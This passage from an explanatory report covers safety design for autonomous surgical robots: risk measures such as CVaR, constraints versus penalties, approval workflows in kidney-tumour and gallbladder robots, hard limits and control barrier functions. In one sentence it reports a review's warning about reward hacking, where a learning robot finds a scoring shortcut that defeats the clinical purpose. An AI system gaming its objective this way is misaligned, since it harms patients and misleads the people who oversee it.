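- A penalty puts a price *c* on harm. If *g*(*x*) is the expected harm, the robot minimises *f*(*x*) + *c* × *g*(*x*). Insulin pumps can use a similar function that charges more for low blood sugar than for high.
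- A probability constraint caps the chance of severe harm. The robot minimises *f*(*x*) subject to P(*L* ≥ *s*) ≤ *δ*, where *s* is the loss that counts as severe and *δ* is the highest acceptable probability.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases. For the worst fraction *β*, it is the minimum over *z* of *z* + E[max(*L* − *z*, 0)] / *β*. The robot can minimise it or keep it under a limit.

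In the CVaR formula, the best *z* is the loss that marks the start of the worst fraction *β* of outcomes, and the second term adds the average excess above it. With *β* = 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected loss, and as *β* approaches zero it approaches the worst possible loss. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lets the user choose the fraction and gives 0.1 as a typical value. *A Comprehensive Survey on Surgical Digital Twin* (2025), which covers computer models of individual patients, describes CVaR as a way to avoid surgical plans with a high exposure to catastrophic complications.

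Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, explain why roboticists want a measure of risk between the average and the worst case. A passenger wouldn't be reassured that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average, but a car designed only to avoid crashing would stay in the garage. They think probability constraints suit events that either happen or don't, such as a collision. But under these constraints, a loss just above the severe level counts the same as one a hundred times larger.

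A probability cap also needs a stated period. A robot with a 0.5% chance of severe harm on each movement would have a 39% chance of causing it at least once in 100 independent movements. So the designer should set the cap for the whole operation and divide it among the movements.

### One choice, different answers

Suppose a robot has two plans. Plan A has a 1% chance of a loss of 500 and otherwise no loss. Plan B always loses 6. A loss of 300 or more counts as severe.

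| Method | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss, which the treatment threshold also uses | 5 | 6 | A |
| Expected loss plus a penalty of *c* × the chance of severe harm | 5 + 0.01*c* | 6 | A if *c* is below 100, B if it is above |
| Cap of 0.5% on the chance of severe harm | 1%, over the cap | 0% | B |
| Average over the worst 5% of cases (CVaR) | 100 | 6 | B |

Plan A has a CVaR of 100 because its worst 5% of cases consist of the 1% that lose 500 and another 4% that lose nothing, so their average loss is 500 divided by 5.

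Choosing the plan with the lowest expected loss produces the least total harm if the numbers are right. Over 10,000 patients, the total harm is about 50,000 under plan A and 60,000 under plan B. But under plan A, about 100 patients bear all the harm. If the figure of 500 already reflects how bad the injury is for a patient, choosing B requires a further reason, such as a belief that harm should be spread more evenly or doubt about the 1%.

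The cap and CVaR can also lead to different choices. If plan B always lost 200, the cap would still rule out plan A, so the robot would accept a certain loss of 200 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500. With CVaR, the robot would switch to plan A, because plan A's CVaR of 100 is less than 200. CVaR is more sensible here, though its result depends on *β*. In the original example, the robot would choose plan A under CVaR only if the average covered more than the worst 83% of cases.

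*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) shows that a limit on CVaR also caps the probability of a loss above that limit. If the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is at most 50, the chance of losing more than 50 is at most 5%. A designer can therefore use CVaR where the size of a harm matters and a plain cap on probability where any occurrence is unacceptable.

### Why a penalty lets a robot trade safety for speed

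If software treats harm as a penalty to weigh against gains, a robot will accept the harm whenever the gain is larger. Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each second it takes and 10 points for touching an artery. It will touch the artery to save 11 seconds. If the penalty is raised to 100 points, it will still touch the artery to save more than 100 seconds. A constraint that forbids touching the artery rules this out, however much time it would save.

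A cap on risk can lead a robot to a choice that no fixed penalty per percentage point of risk would produce. Suppose a robot can finish in 10 minutes with no risk of injury, 8 minutes with a 2% risk or 5 minutes with a 4% risk. With a 2% cap, it takes 8 minutes, the fastest option allowed. If the software instead adds a time penalty for each percentage point of risk and picks the lowest total, the robot takes 5 minutes when the penalty is below 1.25 minutes per point and 10 minutes when it is above that, but never 8.

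Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same point with a smooth curve. They accept that a suitable penalty weight exists in convex problems, which here would mean that each extra minute saved adds more risk than the last. But the designer still has to find that weight. In one of their examples, which required removing at least half of a neural network's parameters, the search took seven training runs.

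The argument Ramirez and colleagues make about accountability matters even more for medical robots. A developer who lowers a penalty relaxes the safety requirement, but the change can look like routine tuning. A constraint sets a level that a regulator or hospital can check, and anyone who relaxes it has to change that number. Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for soft preferences, and they concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that constraints may not hold on new data.

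Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (October 2026) compared the two approaches in a surgical setting in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*. They simulated an instrument that a person and a robot push at the same time. The instrument has to follow a straight path, go around an obstacle and return to the path. The robot learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

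Zhang and colleagues trained robots with two penalty methods, MADDPG and rMAPPO. Both add up rewards for progress and for staying on the path, and subtract penalties for coming within 7.5 mm of the obstacle or hitting it. The third method uses a constraint. It removes those safety penalties from the reward and calculates a separate safety signal, which is positive if the instrument hits the obstacle or comes within 0.5 mm of it. Training then looks for the lowest number *z* that satisfies:

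max(safety value, task cost − *z*) ≤ 0

Because the formula takes the larger of the two terms instead of adding them, good progress can't make up for a positive safety value.

The robots trained with a simulated human, which was either a second learning program or a fixed controller that behaved like a spring and damper. Zhang and colleagues then tested the robots in several ways, including with two real operators. The table shows three of the tests. "On path" is the share of time within 10 mm of the planned line, and "too close" is the share within 7.5 mm of the obstacle.

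| Test | Method | Progress to goal | On path | Too close | In collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New obstacle: trained on a sphere, tested on a cube | MADDPG | 60% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| | rMAPPO | 96% | 30% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| | Constraint | 93% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hollow cone with holes | MADDPG | 58% | 88% | 0.6% | 0% |
| | rMAPPO | 99.6% | 80% | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| | Constraint | 99.5% | 36% | 0.3% | 0% |
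| Sphere, with real operators and robots trained with the fixed controller | MADDPG | Reached | 23% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| | rMAPPO | Reached | 24% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| | Constraint | Reached | 20% | 0.2% | 0% |

The constrained robot never collided in these tests, but it took wider detours to avoid obstacles. On the cone, its typical distance from the planned path was 26 mm, compared with 8 mm for rMAPPO. In a patient, a wide detour around one structure could lead into another. MADDPG had no collisions with the new obstacle, but this is less impressive because the instrument stayed in front of the cube for a long time and covered only 60% of the route.

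The constraint did not always make the robot slower. With real operators, the constrained robot in the table finished in about 9 seconds on average, roughly the same as MADDPG and a little faster than rMAPPO. But the constraint sometimes made the robot worse at following the path without making it safer. In a simpler simulated test, with a sphere and a learning partner, neither rMAPPO nor the constrained robot came too close to the obstacle, yet rMAPPO stayed on the path 61% of the time and the constrained robot only 3%.

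The results fit the argument for constraints, but they are weak evidence for surgery. The two operators had also helped calibrate the equipment, the obstacles were rigid, and the cone test used only three trained robots per method. The methods also differed in more than their treatment of safety, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference in results. This constraint only shapes what the robot learns, so the robot can still break it in a new situation. A designer would therefore also want a safety filter to check commands during the operation.

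Few researchers have tried explicit constraints on surgical robots that learn. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, reviewed 220 studies and found that fewer than 3% of the applied ones reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation in line with regulations. They found no case of such a robot operating autonomously on a living person. They also warn of "reward hacking", in which a robot finds a shortcut that scores well but defeats the clinical purpose. Constraints don't remove this problem, because a robot can also satisfy a badly worded one in a harmful way.

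### Who sets the weights

All four methods require someone to make a value judgement when setting the ratio of harm to benefit, the penalty for harm, the acceptable probability or the fraction of worst cases. For AEDs, a professional association set the accuracy goals and manufacturers choose the cut-offs, but patients might choose differently.

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, measured how many false alarms patients and professionals would accept to find one more cancer. They asked 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals to choose between two CT scans for bowel cancer. One scan would find an extra cancer for every 5,000 people screened but also produce more false alarms. The researchers increased the number of false alarms until people stopped choosing that scan. The median patient accepted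 4,250 false alarms for each extra cancer found, while the median professional accepted 1,250. This puts the treatment threshold, the chance of cancer above which they would want further investigation, at about 0.02% for patients and 0.08% for professionals.

I would not copy these answers straight into software.

The highest number of false alarms offered was 4,250, and 27 patients accepted it, so the true median could be higher. Boone and colleagues told participants that 1 in 500 follow-up examinations perforates the bowel. At that rate, 4,250 false alarms would cause 8 or 9 perforations for each extra cancer found. About a third of those who initially accepted any number of false alarms changed their minds after hearing more about the harms, which suggests that answers depend partly on how people understand the question.

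Publishing the point at which the decision would change can make weights easier to judge. *LLM-Guided Adaptive Cost Calibration in Active Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biosignals* does this for software that detects Parkinson's disease. In a hypothetical clinic, the more sensitive version is better only if missing a case is more than about 5.24 times as bad as an unnecessary test. Clinicians and patients can discuss that figure without understanding the software. The equivalent figure for plans A and B is a penalty of 100.

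Designers can also use the weights to work out how much accuracy they need. *Targeted test evaluation* recommends setting the minimum sensitivity and specificity before a study begins, based on the consequences of each error and how common the condition is. It also describes how to infer a threshold from existing practice, using the probability of disease at which doctors already consider a comparable action justified.

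A patient's own preferences can enter the formula directly. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a number, RV, which expresses how bad the patient considers that harm relative to the disease outcome. The threshold becomes:

*p* > RV × treatment harm / (relative risk reduction × risk of the outcome if untreated)

Suppose a treatment seriously harms 2% of patients and prevents 80% of bad outcomes, which would otherwise affect 25% of people with the disease. If the patient considers the treatment harm and the bad outcome equally bad, RV is 1 and the threshold is 10%. If the patient considers the treatment harm three times as bad, the threshold rises to 30%.

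For planned surgery, a surgeon could discuss this number with the patient and enter it before the robot proposes a plan. A violinist might accept a longer operation to reduce a small risk of nerve damage in the hand. An unconscious patient can't state a preference, so an AED has to use weights chosen for the whole population. A patient's preference should probably affect only the choice among plans that satisfy the hard limits, because otherwise a mistake in entering it could remove a protection.

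### When the probabilities are wrong

Probabilities are well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Poor calibration can make a treatment threshold produce wrong decisions even when the weights are right. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the software reports a 30% chance of disease for patients whose real chance is 10%. It will treat them all, although they would be better off on average without treatment.

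Small errors in estimated risk matter most when two options are close. Plan A's expected loss is lower than plan B's only if the chance of losing 500 is below 1.2%. To measure a 1% risk to within 0.2 percentage points, a designer would need about 10,000 comparable cases. A cap on the rate of severe harm is also hard to verify. Even if no severe harm occurs, it takes about 600 cases to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. Few surgical robots will have that much data for each type of plan and patient.

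Minimising CVaR gives a robot some protection against large underestimates of the risk. Akella and colleagues explain that CVaR equals the highest expected loss over a set of altered probabilities. With *β* = 5%, the set includes every distribution in which no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as originally estimated. For plan A, the worst of these raises the chance of losing 500 from 1% to 20%, which gives an expected loss of 100, the same as its CVaR.

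But this protection doesn't cover outcomes to which the model assigns zero probability, because 20 times zero is still zero. If a robot's model leaves out the chance of a leg shifting, CVaR can't account for it. *RCSP* (2026), which uses CVaR to plan robot movements, states a similar limit. Its mathematical result holds under the robot's own model of what might happen, and the paper doesn't claim safety if that model is wrong.

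Accuracy can also drop when conditions change. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* reports that one AED algorithm detected every case of ventricular fibrillation in clean recordings but only about 72% when chest compressions distorted the signal. A threshold chosen from the clean recordings would rest on error rates that are wrong during compressions. Designers should therefore check calibration separately for each condition the robot will work in, and have it stop or ask when it encounters one they haven't tested.

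## Making the robot wait for approval

The label "ask" doesn't specify how the supervisor gives permission. A supervisor can approve a whole plan before the robot starts, approve each step, hold down a pedal for as long as the robot moves, or let the robot proceed unless something looks wrong. The choice affects how many mistakes the supervisor can catch and how long the patient waits.

### Ways to give permission

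Approving a whole plan works best when the tissue won't move after the robot measures it. The surgeon decides once, before the first cut, and can take as long as necessary. Bone-milling robots and the prostate waterjet work this way. STAR, the robot that sews intestine, also needs approval only for its plan, according to *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*.

If the supervisor approves each step, the robot can measure again between approvals, so each plan reflects the patient's current anatomy. But this interrupts the supervisor more often, which may make them consider each approval less carefully.

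A hold-to-run pedal lets the robot move only while the surgeon presses it. Letting go is quicker than finding a stop button, and the robot also stops if the surgeon faints or walks away. Many industrial robots have a three-position version of this switch, which stops the machine if the operator either lets go or clenches in alarm. But a pressed pedal only shows that someone is there. A surgeon who holds the pedal down for ten minutes may be giving only token approval. A pedal is therefore more useful alongside plan approval than as a replacement for it.

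Letting the robot act unless someone objects takes the least time. However, the robot treats silence as approval, and the supervisor may be silent because they are looking at something else.

A person can also approve rules instead of plans. *SurgeCount* (2026) describes a robot that separates and counts overlapping surgical sponges. An operator writes down the permitted sequences of steps, with a visual check for each step. The software can choose what to do next only when a step ends. This avoids repeated requests for approval, but the operator has to foresee every sequence the robot might need.

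### A kidney robot that asks before every cut

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed recent example of step-by-step approval, a robot that removes kidney tumours. The team tested it on hydrogel models of four patients' kidneys. In a partial nephrectomy, the surgeon removes the tumour and a margin of healthy tissue around it. If a cut enters the tumour, cancer cells may stay behind, and the surgeon often learns of this only when pathology results arrive hours or days later.

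The robot's target margin is 6 mm of healthy tissue around the tumour. One arm carries a depth camera and a needle that cuts with electric current, and the other holds the tumour with a vacuum gripper. The camera captures only the surface, so a neural network estimates where the tumour, margin and kidney lie underneath. Kilmer and colleagues trained separate networks for each kidney on simulated images that included thousands of stages of cutting.

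The software has 15 states:

- **State 1** records the arms' home positions and loads preset poses.
- **States 2 to 4** position the camera, capture the surface and estimate the anatomy. On the first pass, the supervisor clicks on the kidney in the image so that the software knows what to look for.
- **State 5** plans an incision around the tumour. The supervisor approves the plan or sends the robot back to state 2.
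- **States 6 to 8** turn the robot's wrist, make the incision and turn the wrist back.
- **States 9 and 10** lower the gripper, grasp the tumour and lift it slightly. The robot then returns to state 2 for a new picture.
- **State 11** plans the next cut beneath the tumour, which advances by 3 mm. The supervisor again approves the plan or sends the robot back to state 2.
- **State 12** makes that cut while the gripper pulls the tumour a little further away. The robot then returns to state 2 to prepare the next one.
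- **States 13 to 15** withdraw the needle, release the vacuum and send the gripper arm home.

The workflow has only two approval points, but the one for deep cuts repeats with each cut. In the experiments, each operation needed one incision and 7 to 10 deep cuts, so the supervisor had to approve 8 to 11 plans.

Kilmer and colleagues describe four safety interlocks:

- An assistant can disable outside control of the arms from a handheld panel, or unplug the cutting tool.
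- The supervisor can halt the arms from the computer. The stop takes effect within 0.002 seconds on the cutting arm and 0.008 seconds on the gripper arm, whatever state the workflow is in.
- The controller limits speed to 2 mm/s during cutting, 5 mm/s near tissue and 60 mm/s in free space.
- The cutting arm cannot move until the supervisor approves the plan on the screen.

Under a strict definition, only the approval step is an interlock, since it makes the cut impossible until a condition is met. The speed caps are hard limits, and the other two are ways to stop. Kilmer and colleagues call plan approval the principal protection against unintended cutting. That makes sense for this operation, because a stop button doesn't help much when nobody can see the error.

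### What the approvals achieved

The robot removed all eight tumours with clear margins, using 77 cuts. The margins differed from the 6 mm target by an average of 1.61 mm.

Kilmer and colleagues also tested a single-plan version, which took one picture at the start and assumed that the tumour and margin would keep their shape and move with the gripper. A kidney surgeon operated on the same four models by hand.

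| | New picture and plan for each cut | Single plan | Surgeon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operations attempted | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Clear margins | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Average margin | 6.41 mm | 3.78 mm (three tumours) | 4.25 mm |
| Closest cut to the tumour, on average | 2.17 mm | Entered the tumour | 0.57 mm |
| Kidney tissue removed | 11.6 cm³ | 7.4 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |
| Average duration | 12 min 2 s | 6 min 31 s | 3 min 46 s |

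The single-plan robot cut into three tumours. The supervisor halted the fourth operation because the cutting tool came too close to the vacuum pad. Kilmer and colleagues think this version failed because the tissue stretched when the gripper pulled on it, leaving less margin than the robot had calculated.

This comparison shows the value of new pictures more than the value of approval. The single-plan robot had no new data, so replanning would have been pointless. Kilmer and colleagues did not test a robot that took new pictures but needed no approval, so it is unclear how much the supervisor contributed.

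The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times. If each request followed a plan on the screen, the supervisor rejected 20 of 97 plans, or about 21%. The usual reason was that the network's picture of the anatomy differed from what the supervisor could see, because stray points from the background had entered the depth image. When Kilmer and colleagues turned off a filter that removes such points, the average error in the tumour's position rose from 2.1 mm to 13.2 mm, more than twice the planned margin.

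Some of the rejected plans were probably dangerous, but nobody carried them out to check. Researchers could test these plans on spare hydrogel kidneys to learn how many rejections were necessary. That would help to estimate the robot's error rate and the share of errors that the supervisor catches.

Rejections also took time. The two operations on the second patient's model took 593 seconds with one new plan and 1,057 seconds with eight, or about 66 seconds more for each additional plan. Failed vacuum grasps, which happened only with this model, may account for some of the extra time. In a real operation, the surgeon usually clamps the kidney's blood supply before cutting, so the kidney would go without blood while the supervisor decides.

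The surgeon was about three times as fast and removed less healthy tissue, but cut within 1 mm of the tumour in every operation. The comparison involved one surgeon, who used different tools and was not told to leave a 6 mm margin. Kilmer and colleagues accept that it does not show that the robot is at least as good as a surgeon.

### How long a supervisor has to object

Once a robot starts moving the wrong way, the time a person has to object is the distance to the nearest harm divided by the tool's speed. At the kidney robot's cutting limit of 2 mm/s, the needle would cross a 6 mm margin in 3 seconds, and at 5 mm/s in 1.2 seconds.

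Other robots move much faster. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed limit of 50 mm/s for a robot that removed the appendix from live rabbits. The table applies the same calculation to all three speeds and adds how far the tool would travel if the supervisor took a hypothetical 1.5 seconds to notice an error and stop the robot.

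| Speed | Source of the figure | Time to cross 6 mm | Distance travelled in 1.5 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 mm/s | Kidney robot, cutting | 3 s | 3 mm |
| 5 mm/s | Kidney robot, near tissue but not touching it | 1.2 s | 7.5 mm |
| 50 mm/s | Rabbit robot, controller limit | 0.12 s | 75 mm |

This supervisor would stop a needle moving at 2 mm/s halfway across the margin, but a needle moving at 5 mm/s would already be in the tumour. The robot's stopping delay of 0.002 seconds hardly matters in comparison, since the cutting arm moves only 0.004 mm in that time.

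Even the 3-second estimate is optimistic. On average, the closest cut in each operation came within 2.17 mm of the tumour, a distance the needle could cross in about 1.1 seconds. The estimate also depends on the supervisor seeing the error as soon as it begins, but during the deep cuts, margin tissue can hide the tumour completely, so a supervisor may watch the needle enter it without realising. The time to object is more useful for visible problems, such as the near-collision that led to the halt in the single-plan test.

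Slowing the robot gives the supervisor more time but prolongs the operation. A 40 mm cut takes 20 seconds at 2 mm/s and 8 seconds at 5 mm/s. Over ten cuts, the slower speed adds two minutes.

### SRT-H and acting unless someone objects

SRT-H, a surgical robot from Johns Hopkins, does not wait for anyone to approve its next step. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that it succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders it was given outside the body, without human intervention. It performed only the middle part of a gallbladder removal, which involves placing three clips on the artery and three on the bile duct, then cutting each tube between the clips.

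SRT-H learned from recordings of people operating the same type of robot. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, one model processes the five most recent camera frames every 3 seconds and outputs either the next of 17 steps or a correction, such as "move right arm to the right". A second model turns this instruction into about 2 seconds of movement. A surgeon who had to approve every instruction would get 20 requests a minute.

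ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per operation. One video on the project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once before the planning model redirects it to one.

These corrections probably explain much of the robot's success. The planning model predicted the next step correctly 97% of the time. If each of the 17 steps had depended on one prediction, and any error had ruined the operation, the robot would have completed only about 60% of operations. The robot chooses again every 3 seconds, so it can often recover from a bad choice.

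Although the robot operated "without human intervention", it paused for people to load clips and swap tools, which a surgical nurse normally does. A surgeon could also have stopped it and taken over. Axel Krieger, one of its developers, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the team ran it "quite slow so we can intervene if something happens". In a small comparison, it was about 41% slower than a surgeon.

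Kilmer, Krieger and colleagues chose not to use this approach for tumours because, they argue, SRT-H relies on detecting and correcting mistakes, while a cut into a tumour is often impossible to see or reverse. This seems right, and it also applies to parts of gallbladder surgery. A robot can reposition a clip applier that has missed, but it can't undo a cut through the wrong duct. A designer could let SRT-H place clips by itself and require authorisation only before it cuts the artery and the bile duct. The robot would then make two requests per operation, each at a moment when it could easily wait.

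### Trials on live animals

Krieger said in July 2025 that the next step was to test SRT-H in live pigs. No results from such a trial appear to have come out by early December 2026. The closest published work from the same laboratory still uses organs outside the body. In *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control*, Fan, Eagleson and colleagues (2026) pumped artificial blood through pig spleens, cut them, and had a supervised robot suck away the blood and seal the wounds with heat. The robot treated 82.9% of the bleeding surface on average across seven injuries.

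Other teams have gone further by testing their robots on live animals. In a trial on four pigs, STAR placed its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. But that trial came before SRT-H, and STAR followed engineered plans instead of learning from demonstrations.

In the most relevant later trial, Yee and colleagues trained their robot on recordings of a surgeon operating with ordinary hand-held instruments, then tested it on four live rabbits. In three of them, it completed the appendix removal from the first approach to the electrosurgical cut without the surgeon touching the instruments. It was in control for 15 to 34 seconds each time. All four animals survived the week of observation after surgery.

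The surgeon pressed a key to tell the robot which phase it was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. The surgeon could also take back control at any time. The electrosurgical tool could fire only if the software's request exceeded a threshold twice in a row, the cutting jaw was closed, the tool was armed and an operator interlock allowed it. The jaw was closed in all 108 recorded samples of the robot using the tool.

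In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over control while one arm was in an awkward configuration. Software that enforces the arm's joint limits stopped the arm before the robot's learned program could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. The surgeon's decision to hand over had not prevented this, so an automatic check that didn't depend on approval was useful.

In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), the surgeon gives the robot permission by moving. When the surgeon points an instrument at a piece of bowel, the robot grasps it, then holds still until the surgeon takes the other end before pulling. It completed 17 of 20 attempts on an artificial bowel and 12 of 15 on pig bowel outside the body. The team has also shown it working in live pigs, but in a preliminary demonstration without success rates.

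Some robots reported to have operated on live animals were not autonomous. For example, surgeons controlled the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from pigs, in a case that Cockerill (2026) reported in July in *World First*.

### What the approval screen must show

Approval does little to prevent errors if the supervisor can judge only whether a plan looks tidy. The kidney robot shows each planned cut in a 3D viewer. Its supervisor caught bad plans by comparing the anatomy identified by the network with the real kidney, so the screen should show the plan over a current image of the patient and the time the image was taken.

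That comparison only works for anatomy the supervisor can see. If the network puts a hidden tumour in the wrong place, the planner will draw a cut around that place and the screen will still show a comfortable margin, so the supervisor needs a second source of information. Kilmer and colleagues suggest adding ultrasound or fluorescence imaging and alerting the surgeon when it does not match the network's output. They also suggest using the network's uncertainty to trigger a new plan automatically, so that the supervisor would not have to spot every poor picture.

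The screen should also show how far the actual cut could differ from the plan. The kidney robot aimed for a 6 mm margin everywhere, but its closest cuts averaged 2.17 mm from the tumour. A supervisor who sees only "6 mm" is approving a safer cut than the robot is likely to make. It would be better to display the smallest margin likely in practice, which designers could estimate from earlier tests.

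If the robot runs checks before asking for approval, the supervisor needs to know whether a failed check blocks the action or is only a warning. In the rabbit trial, the surgeon compared six measurements of the instruments' starting position with their ranges in the training recordings. All six were in range for the first rabbit, but only four for the second and third. The surgeon went ahead and both operations succeeded. That may have been good judgement, but surgeons may learn to ignore a check that is easy to dismiss.

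The screen should show exactly what the button permits, how long the permission lasts and what the robot will do after a refusal. Refusing should be as easy as approving. With the kidney robot, a refusal leads to a new picture and a new plan, so a doubtful supervisor loses about a minute. If refusing meant abandoning the robot and finishing by hand, a supervisor might approve plans that should be checked again, even without automation bias.

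### How approval goes wrong

**Plans go out of date.** The clearest case is the single-plan kidney robot, whose plan stopped matching the tissue as soon as the vacuum came on. Approving each cut reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the kidney robot still moves between taking a picture and finishing the cut, and its gripper pulls on the tissue during the cut. The hydrogel kidneys also did not bleed or move with a patient's breathing.

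One remedy is to make an approval expire if the tissue moves. The robot would take another picture just before cutting, compare it with the one used to plan the cut, and request approval again if the tissue had moved more than a set distance. The computing would be quick, since the kidney robot needs only about 0.35 seconds to capture a picture and work out the anatomy. Repositioning would be slower, because the camera is on the cutting arm, which has to move between taking the picture and cutting. Kilmer and colleagues suggest putting the camera on a separate arm, which would make this check much more practical.

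**One approval can cover too many actions.** In six of the eight successful kidney operations, the supervisor rejected at least one plan. If a single click at the start had authorised every cut, the robot would have carried out those plans, even with new pictures before each cut. The kidney robot's workflow also has no separate approval for the vacuum grasp, which follows the first incision. The grasp failed three times, and a person had to reattach the gripper. These failures did not harm the hydrogel model, but a failed grasp could tear real tissue. Designers should therefore check which actions each approval covers, including those between cuts, and require separate approval for any the supervisor might want to refuse.

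Yee and colleagues originally wanted software to recognise the surgical phase from video. In simulation, using the software's prediction instead of the correct phase cut the robot's success rate from 81% to 25%. On a dead rabbit, the software typically jumped to the final phase, cutting, within about 11 seconds. On the live rabbits, its prediction matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time, which is why the surgeon set the phase by hand.

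Permission by gesture can fail in the same way. When Mazza and colleagues tried a general-purpose robot model on their bowel task, it completed none of its 20 attempts and often pulled before it had a secure grip or before the surgeon was ready.

Switching between manual and automatic control can also cause confusion. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes a test in a live pig in which a robot holding the camera alternated between following the instruments and following the surgeon's hand. A surgeon who mistakes the mode of such a robot might get an unexpected view, but with a cutting robot the same mistake could cause an unexpected cut. A cutting robot should therefore display its mode where the surgeon is already looking and require a deliberate action to enter any mode that can cut.

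A robot can also change the mode itself by handing control back to the surgeon. In *SuFIA*, Moghani, Doorenbos and colleagues (2024) built a language-model-based surgical assistant that does this when it has too little information to continue. This is safer than guessing, provided the surgeon notices the handover and the robot holds still until someone takes over.

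## Limits on movement and force, and stopping safely

Hard limits restrict where the tool can go, how fast it can move and how much force it can apply, even if the supervisor has approved a plan that would exceed them. If something still goes wrong, the robot has to stop, and the designer has to decide in advance what it will then do with any tissue it is holding.

### Forbidden regions around anatomy

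A forbidden region is a volume, defined in software, that the tool may not enter. It is one kind of virtual fixture, which engineers also call an active constraint.

Orthopaedic surgeons used these boundaries first because bone is rigid and easy to track. ROBODOC, which first operated on a patient in 1992, milled a planned cavity in the thigh bone by itself. Later in the 1990s, engineers at Imperial College London developed Acrobot (short for "active constraint robot"), which had the surgeon guide the cutter by hand. The arm moved freely inside the permitted region and pushed back at its edge. Today's Mako robots for hip and knee replacement work in much the same way. NAVIO and its successor Cori are handheld tools whose software slows or retracts the cutter when it leaves the planned region.

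An arm that pushes back like a spring can still be pushed slightly past its boundary. If it resists with 20 newtons for each millimetre past the boundary, a surgeon who leans on it with 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water, will push the cutter 1 mm too far. Designers therefore put the software boundary some distance inside the real one. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does this for an industrial arm, placing its limits a fixed distance short of the physical wall and ceiling.

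Boundaries can fail in use. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* found six failures of protective measures among about 140 reports to the Australian regulator, five with NAVIO or Cori and one with Mako. These numbers are too small to rank the robots and don't account for how many operations each robot performed.

Forbidden regions are harder to use in soft tissue, which moves and stretches. In 2016, surgeons using the da Vinci robot still had to avoid vessels mostly by eye. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) listed barriers based on a model of the patient's anatomy among the improvements that might prevent accidents.

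### Control barrier functions

A boundary that acts only at its edge may be too late for a fast-moving tool. A control barrier function makes the robot slow down as it approaches. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, give the standard definition. Let *x* be the robot's state, such as the position of its tool, and let *h*(*x*) be a number that is positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The safe set is every state where:

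*h*(*x*) ≥ 0

The robot's motion depends partly on its command *u*. If the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* is the motion that happens without any command, then the command must satisfy:

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) + *α*(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which *h* changes. The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and increases with *h*. For arms that take velocity commands, the standard choice is to multiply *h* by a constant, according to *Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026). The condition then becomes:

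d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The robot's safety margin, *h*, may shrink no faster than in proportion to its current size. At the boundary of the safe set, *h* is zero and may not fall further, so a robot that starts in the set and always obeys the condition stays there.

A safety filter enforces this condition on commands from any planner. At each control cycle it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>planned</sub>‖² subject to the condition above

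If the planned command already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends the nearest command that does.

Suppose a robot has to keep its tool at least 2 mm from an artery. If *d* is the distance in millimetres, then *h* = *d* − 2, and the tool may approach the artery at no more than *α*(*d* − 2) millimetres per second. The table gives this limit for two values of the rate constant *α*.

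| Distance from artery | Fastest approach, *α* = 1 per second | Fastest approach, *α* = 5 per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 mm | 4 mm/s | 20 mm/s |
| 4 mm | 2 mm/s | 10 mm/s |
| 3 mm | 1 mm/s | 5 mm/s |
| 2 mm | 0 mm/s | 0 mm/s |
| 1 mm | Must retreat at 1 mm/s or more | Must retreat at 5 mm/s or more |

The filter restricts only motion towards the artery. Suppose the tool is 3 mm away, *α* is 1, and the planner commands 5 mm/s towards the artery and 3 mm/s sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the artery to 1 mm/s and does not change the sideways speed.

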